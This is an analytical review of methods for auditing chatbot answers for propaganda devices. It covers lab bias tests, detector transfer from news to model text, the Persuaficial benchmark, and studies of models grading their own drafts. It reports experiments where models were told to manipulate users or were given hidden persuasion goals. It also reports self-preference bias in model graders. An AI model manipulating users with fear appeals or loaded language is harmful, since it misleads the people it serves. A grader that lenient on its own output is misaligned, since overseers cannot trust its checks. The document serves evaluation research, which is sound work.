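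The results differ much more between languages than between models. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o labelled 82 of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 27 if the answers were independent. The gap in Traditional Chinese, 29 against 19, could easily be due to chance. In English, the counts were one and two, so an audit in English alone would have found almost nothing.

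The models differed more clearly on a separate score for anti-American sentiment. GPT-4o applied that label to 5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese and to none of o3-mini-high's in any language. The article gives the label's threshold as 1 in one place and 2 in another, so it is unclear how strict the label was. GPT-4o and o3-mini-high are both OpenAI models, which is a reason to repeat the test with another grader.

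One person checked a sample of the labels. Huang and colleagues describe balanced samples of 30 positive and 30 negative answers per model, but their published scores for the propaganda label fit 15 positive and 45 negative answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the person would then have accepted 12 of the 15 positive labels and found one missed case among the 45 negative ones.

GPT-4o left about 97% of DeepSeek-R1's answers unflagged. If one in 45 of those contained state-aligned content, GPT-4o overlooked nearly as many cases as it correctly found. That rate is based on a single miss, which is far too little evidence to establish it, so the true amount of state-aligned content remains uncertain.

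### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies also test their models for manipulation and political bias. They typically use a grader, a language model that checks answers against written criteria. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for manipulative cues. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe tests of political bias.

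| Test | Text | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro's replies to people discussing public policy | eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt and false urgency |
| OpenAI | answers to about 500 political and cultural questions, from neutral to highly charged | five kinds of political bias, including language that amplifies the user's stance |
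| Anthropic | answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides | equally good help for both sides, mention of opposing views, and refusals |

The DeepMind test is the closest of the three to a technique audit. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of the test's eight cues in 30.3% of replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when only given a side to argue for. Appeals to fear were among the three most common cues. The eight cues do not include loaded language or false dilemmas.

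The 8.8% rate comes from conversations in which the model had a hidden goal of changing the user's mind, although its instructions also told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The experiment had no condition in which the model simply answered questions, so the figure is not a rate for normal conversation. Rates were also higher in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real people. An audit that relies on simulated users might therefore overstate how often real users encounter manipulative cues.

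The researchers assessed the grader against 5,401 human annotations of individual cues, which they had collected for 499 model replies. These replies covered only public policy, so the researchers did not report cue rates for the finance and health experiments.

OpenAI's test includes one measure related to loaded language, called "user escalation". The grader, GPT-5 thinking, penalises an answer that repeats and strengthens the political framing of the question, such as one that responds to a question about a border "invasion" with even more heated language. The measure does not cover loaded words that an answer introduces in response to a neutral question.

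The final scores combine all five kinds of bias and measure how biased an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A score of 0.107 does not mean that 10.7% of answers were biased. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect.

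OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. None of the other studies here examined real use, but the percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand concerned a political subject, up to 10% of those responses could be biased without contradicting the estimate. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. It gives no error rate for the grader, which was also one of the models under test.

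Anthropic measures whether a model treats two political sides alike. In a typical pair of prompts, the model is asked for help with a Democratic and a Republican position on the same issue, and a grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The setups differed somewhat. For example, the Claude models had their usual system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

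Even-handedness scores are a poor measure of how often a model uses persuasion techniques. Two essays equally full of fear appeals, one for each party, could get a perfect score, while two dull essays could fail if one were much shorter than the other. The paired prompts may be more useful than the scores for an audit of rhetoric, because an auditor could run a technique detector on both answers to see whether one side gets more loaded language.

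Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades on 92% of the pairs that both graded. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Both figures include agreement by chance. If both graders accepted 90% of pairs, for example, 92% agreement would give a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only 0.56.

The graders could also apply the same criteria differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

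People can judge slant too. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models sound more neutral. These judgements show how readers perceive the answers, which a grader can only estimate, but not which words or arguments create that impression.

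For 2026 models, the available results are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that both models respond much like earlier Claude models to prompts about bias and integrity. This result comes from the same broad kind of test, so it doesn't show how often either model uses a fear appeal or a false dilemma.

None of these tests measures how often a model uses loaded language, fear appeals and false dilemmas in answers to ordinary questions. Huang and colleagues have already collected much of the material for such an audit, 1,200 English answers from each of two models to neutral questions that didn't ask for persuasion. An auditor could run a technique detector on these answers and have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged sentences. The results would describe two models from early 2025, but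 the same questions could be put to current ones.

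## Does a detector made for human writing still work on model-written text?

In a January 2026 experiment with about 65,000 model-written texts, prompted detectors recognised blatant persuasion in those texts at least as well as in human writing, but they missed far more persuasion when the model had been instructed to be subtle. The experiment did not include fine-tuned news classifiers. The closest check of those is by Jose and colleagues, whose experts read 200 Llama articles.

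The underlying problem is domain shift, a difference between the text that researchers used to build a detector and the text it labels. This difference may raise or lower the detector's error rates.

### Four differences between news and chatbot answers

A partisan columnist and a chatbot tend to express the same opinion in different styles. The columnist might write that a congestion charge will "bleed drivers dry", and the chatbot that it "may place a significant burden on drivers". A detector that learned loaded language from columnists may not flag the second phrase, and annotators might not agree that it is loaded. Chatbot answers also often give both sides, which can itself be a propaganda technique. Piskorski and colleagues describe false equivalence as a comparison that looks fair because it is balanced, and say that a reader needs to understand the subject to see the flaw. An example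 is "Some doctors think smoking causes cancer, while others are unconvinced."

Chatbots also write in genres that are rare in the news corpora, such as advice, lists, role-play and speeches on request. "Order today, before the offer ends" and "Call an ambulance now, because every minute counts" both press the reader to act immediately, but only the first is a sales trick. A villain's line written for a user's play, such as "Kneel, or your village burns", has the form of a false dilemma but is not an argument addressed to the user.

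The change from articles to dialogue can be hard even for a general model. *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of film dialogues, used GPT-4 to search film scripts for manipulative conversations. Of the 1,378 flagged dialogues that the researchers checked, they rejected 914, or 66%. Manipulation is fairly rare in conversation, which by itself lowers precision, so genre is probably only part of the explanation.

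When a model summarises or quotes a text, it can be unclear whether a claim is the model's own or the source's. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a campaign leaflet and the answer begins, "According to the leaflet, the charge will strangle the town centre. Half the shops will be gone by Christmas." Only the first sentence attributes its claim to the leaflet, so a detector that reads one sentence at a time would treat the second as the model's own prediction.

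The user's prompt may contain the context that makes an answer reasonable. For example, "You have two options, Leeds or York" looks like a false dilemma on its own, but it is accurate if the user has just said they have job offers in those two cities and have turned down everything else. An auditor usually has the prompts and can include them when using a language model prompted to act as a detector, but a classifier trained on isolated sentences has not learned to use them.

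### The Persuaficial experiment

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the author while keeping the subject matter much the same. They took human-written texts from three sources: SemEval-2023 news articles in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian; English posts by diplomats from DIPROMATS 2024; and English arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. From each source and language they drew 500 texts labelled "persuasive" and 500 without that label (580 and 420 for German).

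Four models then wrote new versions of every persuasive text. The models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers used in July 2025. Each model wrote four versions:

- a paraphrase that kept the same level of persuasion
- a subtle rewrite, whose persuasion should be harder to detect
- an intensified rewrite, with stronger persuasion
- an open-ended text, which started from a neutral one-sentence summary and had to contain persuasion

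The resulting benchmark is called Persuaficial. The same four models also served as detectors. Their prompt defined persuasion, listed the six groups of techniques and required a yes or no answer, with instructions to be very conservative and to answer "no" when not fully sure.

The table shows F1 on the English news texts, averaged over the four models that wrote them:

| Detector | Human | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
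|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.812 |

Averaged across the three English sources, F1 was 0.7% lower for paraphrases than for the human originals, 20% lower for subtle rewrites, 5% higher for intensified rewrites and 10% higher for open-ended texts. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that models overdo the obvious cues when prompted to persuade freely or more strongly, which makes the text easier to detect.

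That would be reassuring for an audit of propaganda written on request. It is less informative about ordinary answers, where any persuasion is more likely to resemble the subtle rewrites.

### How many false alarms do these scores imply?

The F1 scores hide how often the detectors flagged texts that had no "persuasive" label. Those rates do not appear in the published tables, but the scores for open-ended texts allow an estimate. Every English test contains 500 persuasive texts and the same 500 non-persuasive ones. If a detector caught all 500 open-ended texts, the only errors left are false alarms (FP), and

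F1 = 1,000 / (1,000 + FP)

GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 of 0.897 on the open-ended texts from three of the four writing models, which implies about 115 false alarms, or 23% of the non-persuasive texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.812, which implies about 232 false alarms, or 46%.

The assumption that the detectors missed nothing is plausible, because their scores on open-ended texts barely change with the model that wrote them. If they missed some, the true rates would be lower. If they missed 5%, for example, the estimates would fall to about 17% and 39%.

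The non-persuasive texts are the same in every test, so each detector's number of false alarms is too. This makes it possible to work out recall for the other versions:

texts caught = F1 × (500 + FP) / (2 − F1)

For GPT-4.1 Mini and the subtle rewrites, this is 0.403 × 615 / 1.597, or about 155 of 500. The same calculation for all four detectors on English news gives:

| Detector | Non-persuasive texts flagged | Human persuasion caught | Subtle rewrites caught |
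|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle persuasion only slightly more often than it flagged texts with no persuasion label. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a much higher F1 on subtle rewrites, but it also flagged nearly half of the non-persuasive texts. Its higher F1 comes partly from flagging texts more readily, despite the instruction to be conservative.

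The implied false positive rates vary widely with the source. They range from 31% to 60% on the diplomats' posts and from 80% to 95% on the Reddit arguments. The Reddit figures probably reflect the labels more than the detectors. People who reply in that forum are trying to change somebody's mind, so a reply without the "persuasive" label may still be full of rhetoric. On the texts in the five other languages, which all come from news, GPT-4.1 Mini's implied rate is between 13% and 22%.

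Some of the "false alarms" on news may also be real instances that the annotators missed, as often happened in the 2019 corpus. A larger problem for auditors is that people wrote all of the non-persuasive texts, so the experiment doesn't measure the false positive rate on neutral model-written text. An audit of everyday answers needs that rate most. It might be lower than the rate on news if the model's prose is calm and balanced, or higher if the answers contain lists of warnings and instructions.

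### Were the subtle rewrites still persuasive?

Missing a rewrite is a detector error only if the persuasion is still there. If a model turns "a suffocating tide of cars pours into the old town" into "traffic in the old town is heavy", the loaded language is gone, and a detector that finds none is correct. The models were instructed to preserve all the original techniques, but a model can fail to do so.

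Modzelewski and colleagues had two trained annotators check 400 of the English texts. Both annotators accepted 88.2% of the texts on every criterion, including faithfulness to the source, and 97.69% on the persuasion criteria. Only about nine texts therefore failed on persuasion. If a quarter of the sample were subtle rewrites, and all nine failures were among them, more than 90% of the subtle rewrites would still count as persuasive. That loss is too small to explain why GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 72% to 31%.

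However, the annotators' standard was low. A text passed as persuasive if it used any one of six broad strategies, so a rewrite could lose four of its five devices and still pass. The annotators also saw the instructions behind each text, and the sample contained only texts that were meant to persuade. The check supports the claim that detectors overlook subtle persuasion, but it doesn't show how many loaded phrases or fear appeals remained in the rewrites for detectors to find.

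The experiment cannot show which techniques become harder to detect, because each text has only one yes-or-no label. An auditor who wants separate detection rates for loaded language, fear appeals and false dilemmas would need labels for each technique.

### How model-written persuasion differs in style

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 1,500 persuasive English texts with their model-written versions on 196 linguistic features. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the paired texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A d of 1 means the average difference is as large as the usual variation from pair to pair.

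The model-written texts generally used a wider variety of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and repeated words less. They had fewer function words such as "the" and "of", more commas and dashes, and fewer inverted sentences. Other differences depended on the instruction:

- Intensified rewrites had more comparative and superlative adverbs, such as "faster" and "best".
- Subtle rewrites used "might" more often and had more plain statements.
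- Open-ended texts had more commands and infinitives.

The variety of content words had a d of 0.82 in GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases and 1.41 in its open-ended texts. Length may explain part of the higher figure, since the English open-ended texts averaged 60 words and the paraphrases 111, and shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words.

Using these features alone, a simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases from the human originals 76% of the time, and its open-ended texts 97–98% of the time. Yet the paraphrases were almost as easy as the originals to detect as persuasion. So a recognisably different style doesn't necessarily make a detector fail, and removing the obvious cues reduces detection much more.

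The comparison covers only persuasive texts, so many of the differences may be general habits of these models that also appear in their non-persuasive writing. If all the persuasive examples come from models and all the neutral ones from people, as in the Persuaficial tests, a newly trained detector can score well by telling model-written text from human writing, without learning anything about rhetoric.

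### What happens when a trained classifier changes genre

Fine-tuned classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of human writing. In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on news, tweets or political speeches and tested them on the others. A neural network trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.81 on other tweets, but the same kind of network trained on news articles had an F1 of 0.29 on tweets because it found only 20% of the propaganda.

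Other classifiers made the opposite mistake and flagged too much. A network trained on news sentences was tested on whole news articles, half of which were propaganda. It caught 99.8% of the propaganda, but its precision was 50.3%, so it must have flagged nearly every article. Its F1 was 0.67, the same score a program would get by always answering "propaganda".

These experiments used crude labels. Wang and colleagues treated speeches by Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as more propagandistic than those by Winston Churchill and Barack Obama, and tweets from a Russian influence operation in 2016 as more propagandistic than random tweets from 2009. A classifier could separate such groups by period or topic alone. When they removed names and other proper nouns, scores fell in most tests, which suggests that the classifiers had relied on those words.

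Adding more varied training data did not solve the problem. A simple classifier trained only on news articles had an F1 of 0.62 on news sentences, but this dropped to 0.54 when the researchers added speeches and tweets.

In a study of political advertising, training on a small set of advert sentences worked much better than training on news articles. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Persuasion*, trained a classifier on the SemEval-2023 news corpus and applied it to sentences from Facebook adverts for the 2022 Australian election. It classified 59% of them correctly, with an F1 of 0.55. Always answering "persuasive" would have been correct about 56% of the time. When they trained the same type of model on 493 labelled advert sentences instead, both accuracy and F1 rose to 0.82.

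Even an older, simpler classifier reached 0.75 with the advert data, so the source of the labels mattered more than the model. Part of the gain probably came from learning this team's idea of persuasion, since the researchers had labelled the adverts before the SemEval-2023 scheme existed. The test set had only 165 sentences, and the labels did not separate techniques. Even so, most auditors could obtain a few hundred relevant sentences.

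### Training detectors on synthetic examples

Researchers can easily produce labelled examples with a language model, because they choose which techniques to insert. Huang and McKeown (2022) made an early attempt in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, though their aim was to catch disinformation written by people, not to audit a model. They took genuine news articles, had a model replace an important sentence with a false one, and added either an invented quotation from an authority or an emotive word.

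The PropaNews data set has 2,256 examples. Training detectors on it improved their F1 scores for human-written disinformation by 3.62% to 7.69% on two public data sets. This tests whether a detector can identify false articles, so it doesn't show whether one can find propaganda techniques in a model's answers. The techniques inserted into the PropaNews examples are also simple. One example of loaded language changes "clashes" to "deadly clashes", which is a factual description if somebody died.

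*PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of techniques. GPT-3.5 first reduced a real article to an objective summary. The researchers then chose one party's point of view, an intention and a random set of techniques, and GPT-4 wrote a propaganda article that contained them. The dataset has 497 of these generated articles about the war in Ukraine and 593 about politics, plus 79 news articles written by humans.

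Further training on the synthetic political articles helped the 2019 multi-granularity network name techniques in human writing. Its F1 was 0.206 when it learned only from the small human-written set and 0.298 after the further training. The test set contained only about 24 articles, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

For an auditor, the results on model-written articles are more relevant. The table shows how well the same network named techniques in GPT-4's articles about the war:

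| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| About 55 model-written war articles | 0.139 |
| The same, plus about 55 human-written news articles | 0.226 |
| The same, plus about 55 model-written political articles | 0.281 |
| About 300 model-written war articles | 0.591 |

The human-written articles were less helpful for training than the model-written ones, although each human-written article contained more than three times as many marked techniques on average. This suggests that labels on news only partly transfer to model-written text. A fine-tuned Llama model showed the same order with a smaller gap, scoring 0.239 with the human-written articles and 0.265 with the model-written ones. The two synthetic sets also came from the same procedure, so the network may have learned how GPT-4 inserts a technique on request. A fear appeal in an ordinary answer could look quite different.

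Liu and colleagues labeled only the techniques they had asked GPT-4 to use and did not check whether it had used others elsewhere in the article. A detector trained on these articles may learn to ignore real but unlabeled instances.

Human labels on model-written text avoid this problem but are scarce. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), seven people labelled 553 conversations about purchases, personal decisions, referendums and controversial topics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote both sides of the conversations. The annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of conversations where the chatbot was prompted to manipulate, 75% where it was prompted only to be persuasive, and 10% where it was prompted to be helpful.

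A small classifier trained on these conversations did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Contro and colleagues judged neither reliable enough for real monitoring. Their categories include "fear enhancement" but not loaded language or false dilemmas. Annotators had low agreement on fear enhancement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for manipulation in general. The data could help train a detector of fear appeals in advice, but an auditor would first have to relabel the passages using the news corpora's definition.

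### What a minimal adaptation needs

An auditor can adapt an existing detector without building a new corpus from scratch:

1. Put the audit's own prompts to the model, and draw a random sample of sentences from the answers. Random sampling ensures that the sample contains as much harmless text as the audit will.
2. Have at least two people label each technique with the prompt and the whole answer in view. They need a written rule for quotations, summaries, role-play and requested advocacy.
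3. Set aside part of the sample as a test set and run the unchanged detector on it. If the errors are mostly false alarms, a higher probability threshold or a clearer prompt may be enough.
4. If not, train the detector on the rest of the sample. Both the positive and the negative examples should come from the audited model, so that its style gives nothing away.
5. Label a fresh test sample when the model or the type of prompt changes.

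The 493 advert sentences are a rough guide to how much training data is needed, but more than half of the labelled advert sentences were persuasive, and individual techniques are likely to be much rarer in ordinary answers. If 2% of sentences contain a false dilemma, a random sample of 500 will have about ten examples, which is too few to both train and test a detector.

The auditor then has to look for more examples, such as by reading passages that any of several detectors has flagged. Synthetic examples can also help if a person checks every sentence for techniques the prompt didn't request. These extra examples belong only in the training data, because including them in the test set would inflate the detector's scores.

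## Can a model flag these devices in its own drafts?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can label loaded language, appeals to fear or false dilemmas in a draft it has just written. The closest evidence is the Persuaficial experiment, where models missed about as much persuasion in their own texts as in other models' texts when the prompt did not name the author. Experiments on other kinds of checking suggest that a model may be more lenient when told that the text is its own.

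### Knowing a definition and checking a draft

Suppose a user asks the chatbot to check its congestion answer for loaded language. The chatbot has to be able to define loaded language and find examples in a text. It also has to flag "suffocating tide" even though it just wrote that phrase itself.

A model that can use these techniques can't always recognize them. GPT-4 could write articles containing named techniques when Liu and colleagues asked for them, which takes at least a rough grasp of the definitions. Yet none of the models that Jose and Greenstadt tested, including GPT-4, beat the 2019 network at finding loaded language, doubt or exaggeration in news articles. A model that misses "suffocating tide" in its own answer might also miss it in a newspaper, so testing whether authorship matters requires a comparison with similar texts by other writers.

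The set-up of the check may matter as well:

| Set-up | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Same conversation | the user's question, any standing instructions, the draft as its own earlier reply, and a request to check it |
| Fresh conversation, author hidden | the draft as an unsigned text |
| Fresh conversation, author named | the draft with a statement such as "you wrote this" |

The conversation that produced a draft supplies useful context for checking it, such as the job offers that make "Leeds or York" an accurate choice. But it also contains the reasoning and instructions behind the draft, which could make a loaded phrase seem justified. A new conversation normally carries nothing over from the earlier one, so a model could recognise its own unsigned text there only from the style or content.

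### Own and other texts in Persuaficial

Each of the four Persuaficial models judged its own texts and those of the other three, and the prompts didn't name the author. Modzelewski and colleagues published an F1 score for every pair of writer and detector, so readers can check for self-blindness, where a model misses more in its own texts than in comparable texts by others.

On subtle rewrites of English news, GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 of 0.38 on its own texts and between 0.34 and 0.44 on the other models' texts. With its implied false alarms fixed at 115, the formula from the previous section gives the number of its own 500 rewrites that it caught:

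texts caught = 0.3837 × (500 + 115) / (2 − 0.3837) = 146

That is a recall of 29%, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. The table gives the recall for all sixteen pairs, with each detector's result on its own texts in bold:

| Detector | GPT-4.1 Mini's rewrites | Llama's rewrites | Gemma's rewrites | Gemini's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | **29%** | 35% | 26% | 35% |
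| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | **41%** | 33% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60% | 68% | **61%** | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 74% | 66% | **75%** |

The calculation uses an estimate of 115 false alarms, which assumes that the detectors caught every open-ended text. The results support that assumption, because all sixteen counts come out within 0.03 of a whole number, as real counts should. This would no longer be true if the number of false alarms changed by one.

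GPT-4.1 Mini caught fewer of its own rewrites than of Llama's or Gemini's, which might look like self-blindness. But the other three detectors also caught fewer of GPT-4.1 Mini's rewrites than of Llama's or Gemini's, so its rewrites were simply harder to detect. Detectors also differ in how readily they flag anything. A simple way to allow for both differences is to predict each result from three averages:

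expected number caught = detector's average + writer's average − overall average

For GPT-4.1 Mini on its own texts, this gives an expected count of 156 + 244 − 255 = 145, and the model caught 146. Llama caught 204 of its own texts (208 expected), Gemma 303 (295 expected) and Gemini 376 (372 expected).

The same calculation also gives small differences for the diplomats' posts and the Reddit arguments, at most about 8 texts in 500. In six of the twelve comparisons, the detectors caught slightly more of their own texts than expected, and in the other six they caught slightly fewer. The averages include each detector's result on its own texts, which moves the prediction closer to that result. Leaving that result out nearly doubles the differences, but they all stay below three percentage points.

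When the author was hidden, none of the four models was clearly worse at spotting these devices in its own writing than in the other models' writing. They could still share a weakness, which a comparison between models would not reveal. All four caught fewer of the subtle rewrites than of the human originals, whichever model did the rewriting, so asking a second model to check a draft may not help much with subtle persuasion.

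The experiment also differs from ordinary drafting because each rewrite started from a human text, so a person had already decided which fears to raise and which options to leave out. In a real draft, the model makes those choices itself. If it left bus lanes out of the congestion answer because it didn't think of them, it might not think of them when checking for a false dilemma either. The open-ended texts gave the models more freedom, but the detectors caught nearly all of them, so these texts could not reveal a difference in detection between a model's own texts and others.

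### Graders and their own answers

Researchers have studied a related problem, called self-preference, in models that grade answers. A grader with this bias rates its own output higher than it deserves, and higher than similar output from other models. When checking for propaganda techniques, such a model would flag a fear appeal in another model's draft but not an equivalent one in its own.

The closest match to a technique check is an experiment by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about whether an output met a criterion. Some criteria were rules that a program could verify, such as "no commas", so the correct answer was certain. The researchers then calculated a ratio for each grader:

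self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it wrongly passed) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed)

If a grader wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. A grader that wrongly passes both at the same rate has a ratio of 1, even if that rate is high.

On the verifiable writing rules, eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.93. Llama 4 Maverick had 0.71, which means it graded its own output more harshly than that of others. The medical test had no certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders as the reference.

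They also found that self-preference was stronger for negative criteria, which describe a fault the answer should not have. "Contains an appeal to fear" is a criterion of this kind. Self-preference was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, and checking for loaded language and fear appeals involves judging tone and urgent warnings. A majority vote among several models reduced the bias without removing it.

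In the medical experiment reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders ranked the same answer. The graders showed this bias even without being told who had written the answers, and naming the models reduced it by only about 8%.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task in which the models wrote no prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

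Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections a higher average score. But almost every grader liked some of those selections, so the preference could reflect quality. The researchers adjusted for this and excluded two graders whose ratings varied little (on each criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores). This left a preference of 0.003 points for graders' own selections, which is effectively zero.

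The two experiments may differ because prose has more features for a grader to favour. If a model treats a phrase as good medical style, it will tend both to write the phrase and to reward it. Similarly, a model that treats "suffocating tide" as ordinary description may use the phrase in a draft and later fail to flag it, even in an unsigned text. Persuaficial shows little sign of this, but it has only one yes-or-no label per text, which could hide a missed phrase.

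### Telling the model that it is the author

Chae and colleagues also tested whether an authorship label alone affects scores. They showed the graders selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

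Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers showed seven models an argument against an answer. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, if the researchers told them in the prompt they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session.

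This second result suggests that a model may miss fear appeals in its own drafts, because a fear appeal is an argument with a threat as its reason. If a model finds an argument more convincing when it is attributed to the model itself, it may treat the asthma warning in the congestion answer as a good reason rather than a device. The experiment did not test this, and a model could find a warning convincing and still label it correctly. Even so, an auditor loses nothing by leaving the author's name out of the prompt.

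### The same conversation or a fresh one

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated what a model knows from what it corrects in its own replies. He put the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of corrections lost when the error moves into the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

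The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%, which means that for every 100 errors a typical model overcame in a user's message, it overcame only about 36 when the same errors appeared in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

This problem would probably affect a technique check less, because the check includes an explicit request to look for faults, whereas nobody asked the models in Tsui's experiment to check their replies. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often correct the error and only needed a prompt. The models were also not reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer and are trained on many more examples of self-correction.

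Moving a text out of the model's reply does not guarantee a good check either. When Tsui presented models' natural errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The planted errors were simple enough for the models to detect, but many natural errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A false dilemma would be one such error if the model wrote it because it overlooked an option.

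Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared explicit checks in the same conversation and in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
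| Fresh conversation, with the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows held up across repeated runs. A fresh review was better than a second review in the same conversation, but not clearly better than a single review in the same conversation. Song originally reported a larger advantage for fresh reviews. He later excluded one run of single reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

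Even the best method found only about a quarter of the planted errors, so the model's general weakness at this task mattered more than the choice of conversation. The errors were mostly wrong facts, contradictions and omissions. Loaded language might be easier to find because the evidence is in the wording.

The third row raises a practical problem, because an auditor who removes the whole conversation also removes the user's question, which a model may need to judge a false dilemma. In this experiment, the reviewer that received the original prompt did no better than the text-only reviewer, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. For technique checks, a reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the user's question and the answer but leave out the model's reasoning and any instructions about how to write.

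### Accepting a correction

A model might also flag a device but resist changing it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested resistance to correction with 85 drafts that each broke a rule such as "write in capital letters". A program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model decided whether to accept it in a new conversation.

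Models rejected 15.3% of the correct edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to other models' drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections on their own drafts to 2.7 points more, so there was no sign that models resist correct edits more when the draft is their own. When models rejected edits to their own drafts, 38 of their 39 stated reasons concerned a flaw in the edit, such as breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme.

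This comparison mixes the reviewer's strictness with the effect of authorship, which a test of rhetoric should avoid. The outside reviewer was always a different kind of model, and some of these models were much stricter than others. Outside reviewers rejected 8.8% of the edits to GPT-4o mini's drafts but 43.6% of those to Llama 3.3 70B's. If every model had reviewed every draft, Guey and Bougault could have separated strictness from authorship, as the calculation for Persuaficial does.

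Capital letters are also much less open to interpretation than loaded language. A model could hardly argue that a lower-case sentence is in capitals, but it could easily argue that "suffocating" is a fair description of heavy traffic. The experiment therefore suggests that a model will accept a specific correction whose value is clear, but whether it would accept a correction to its rhetoric is untested.

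### Checking text written in a role

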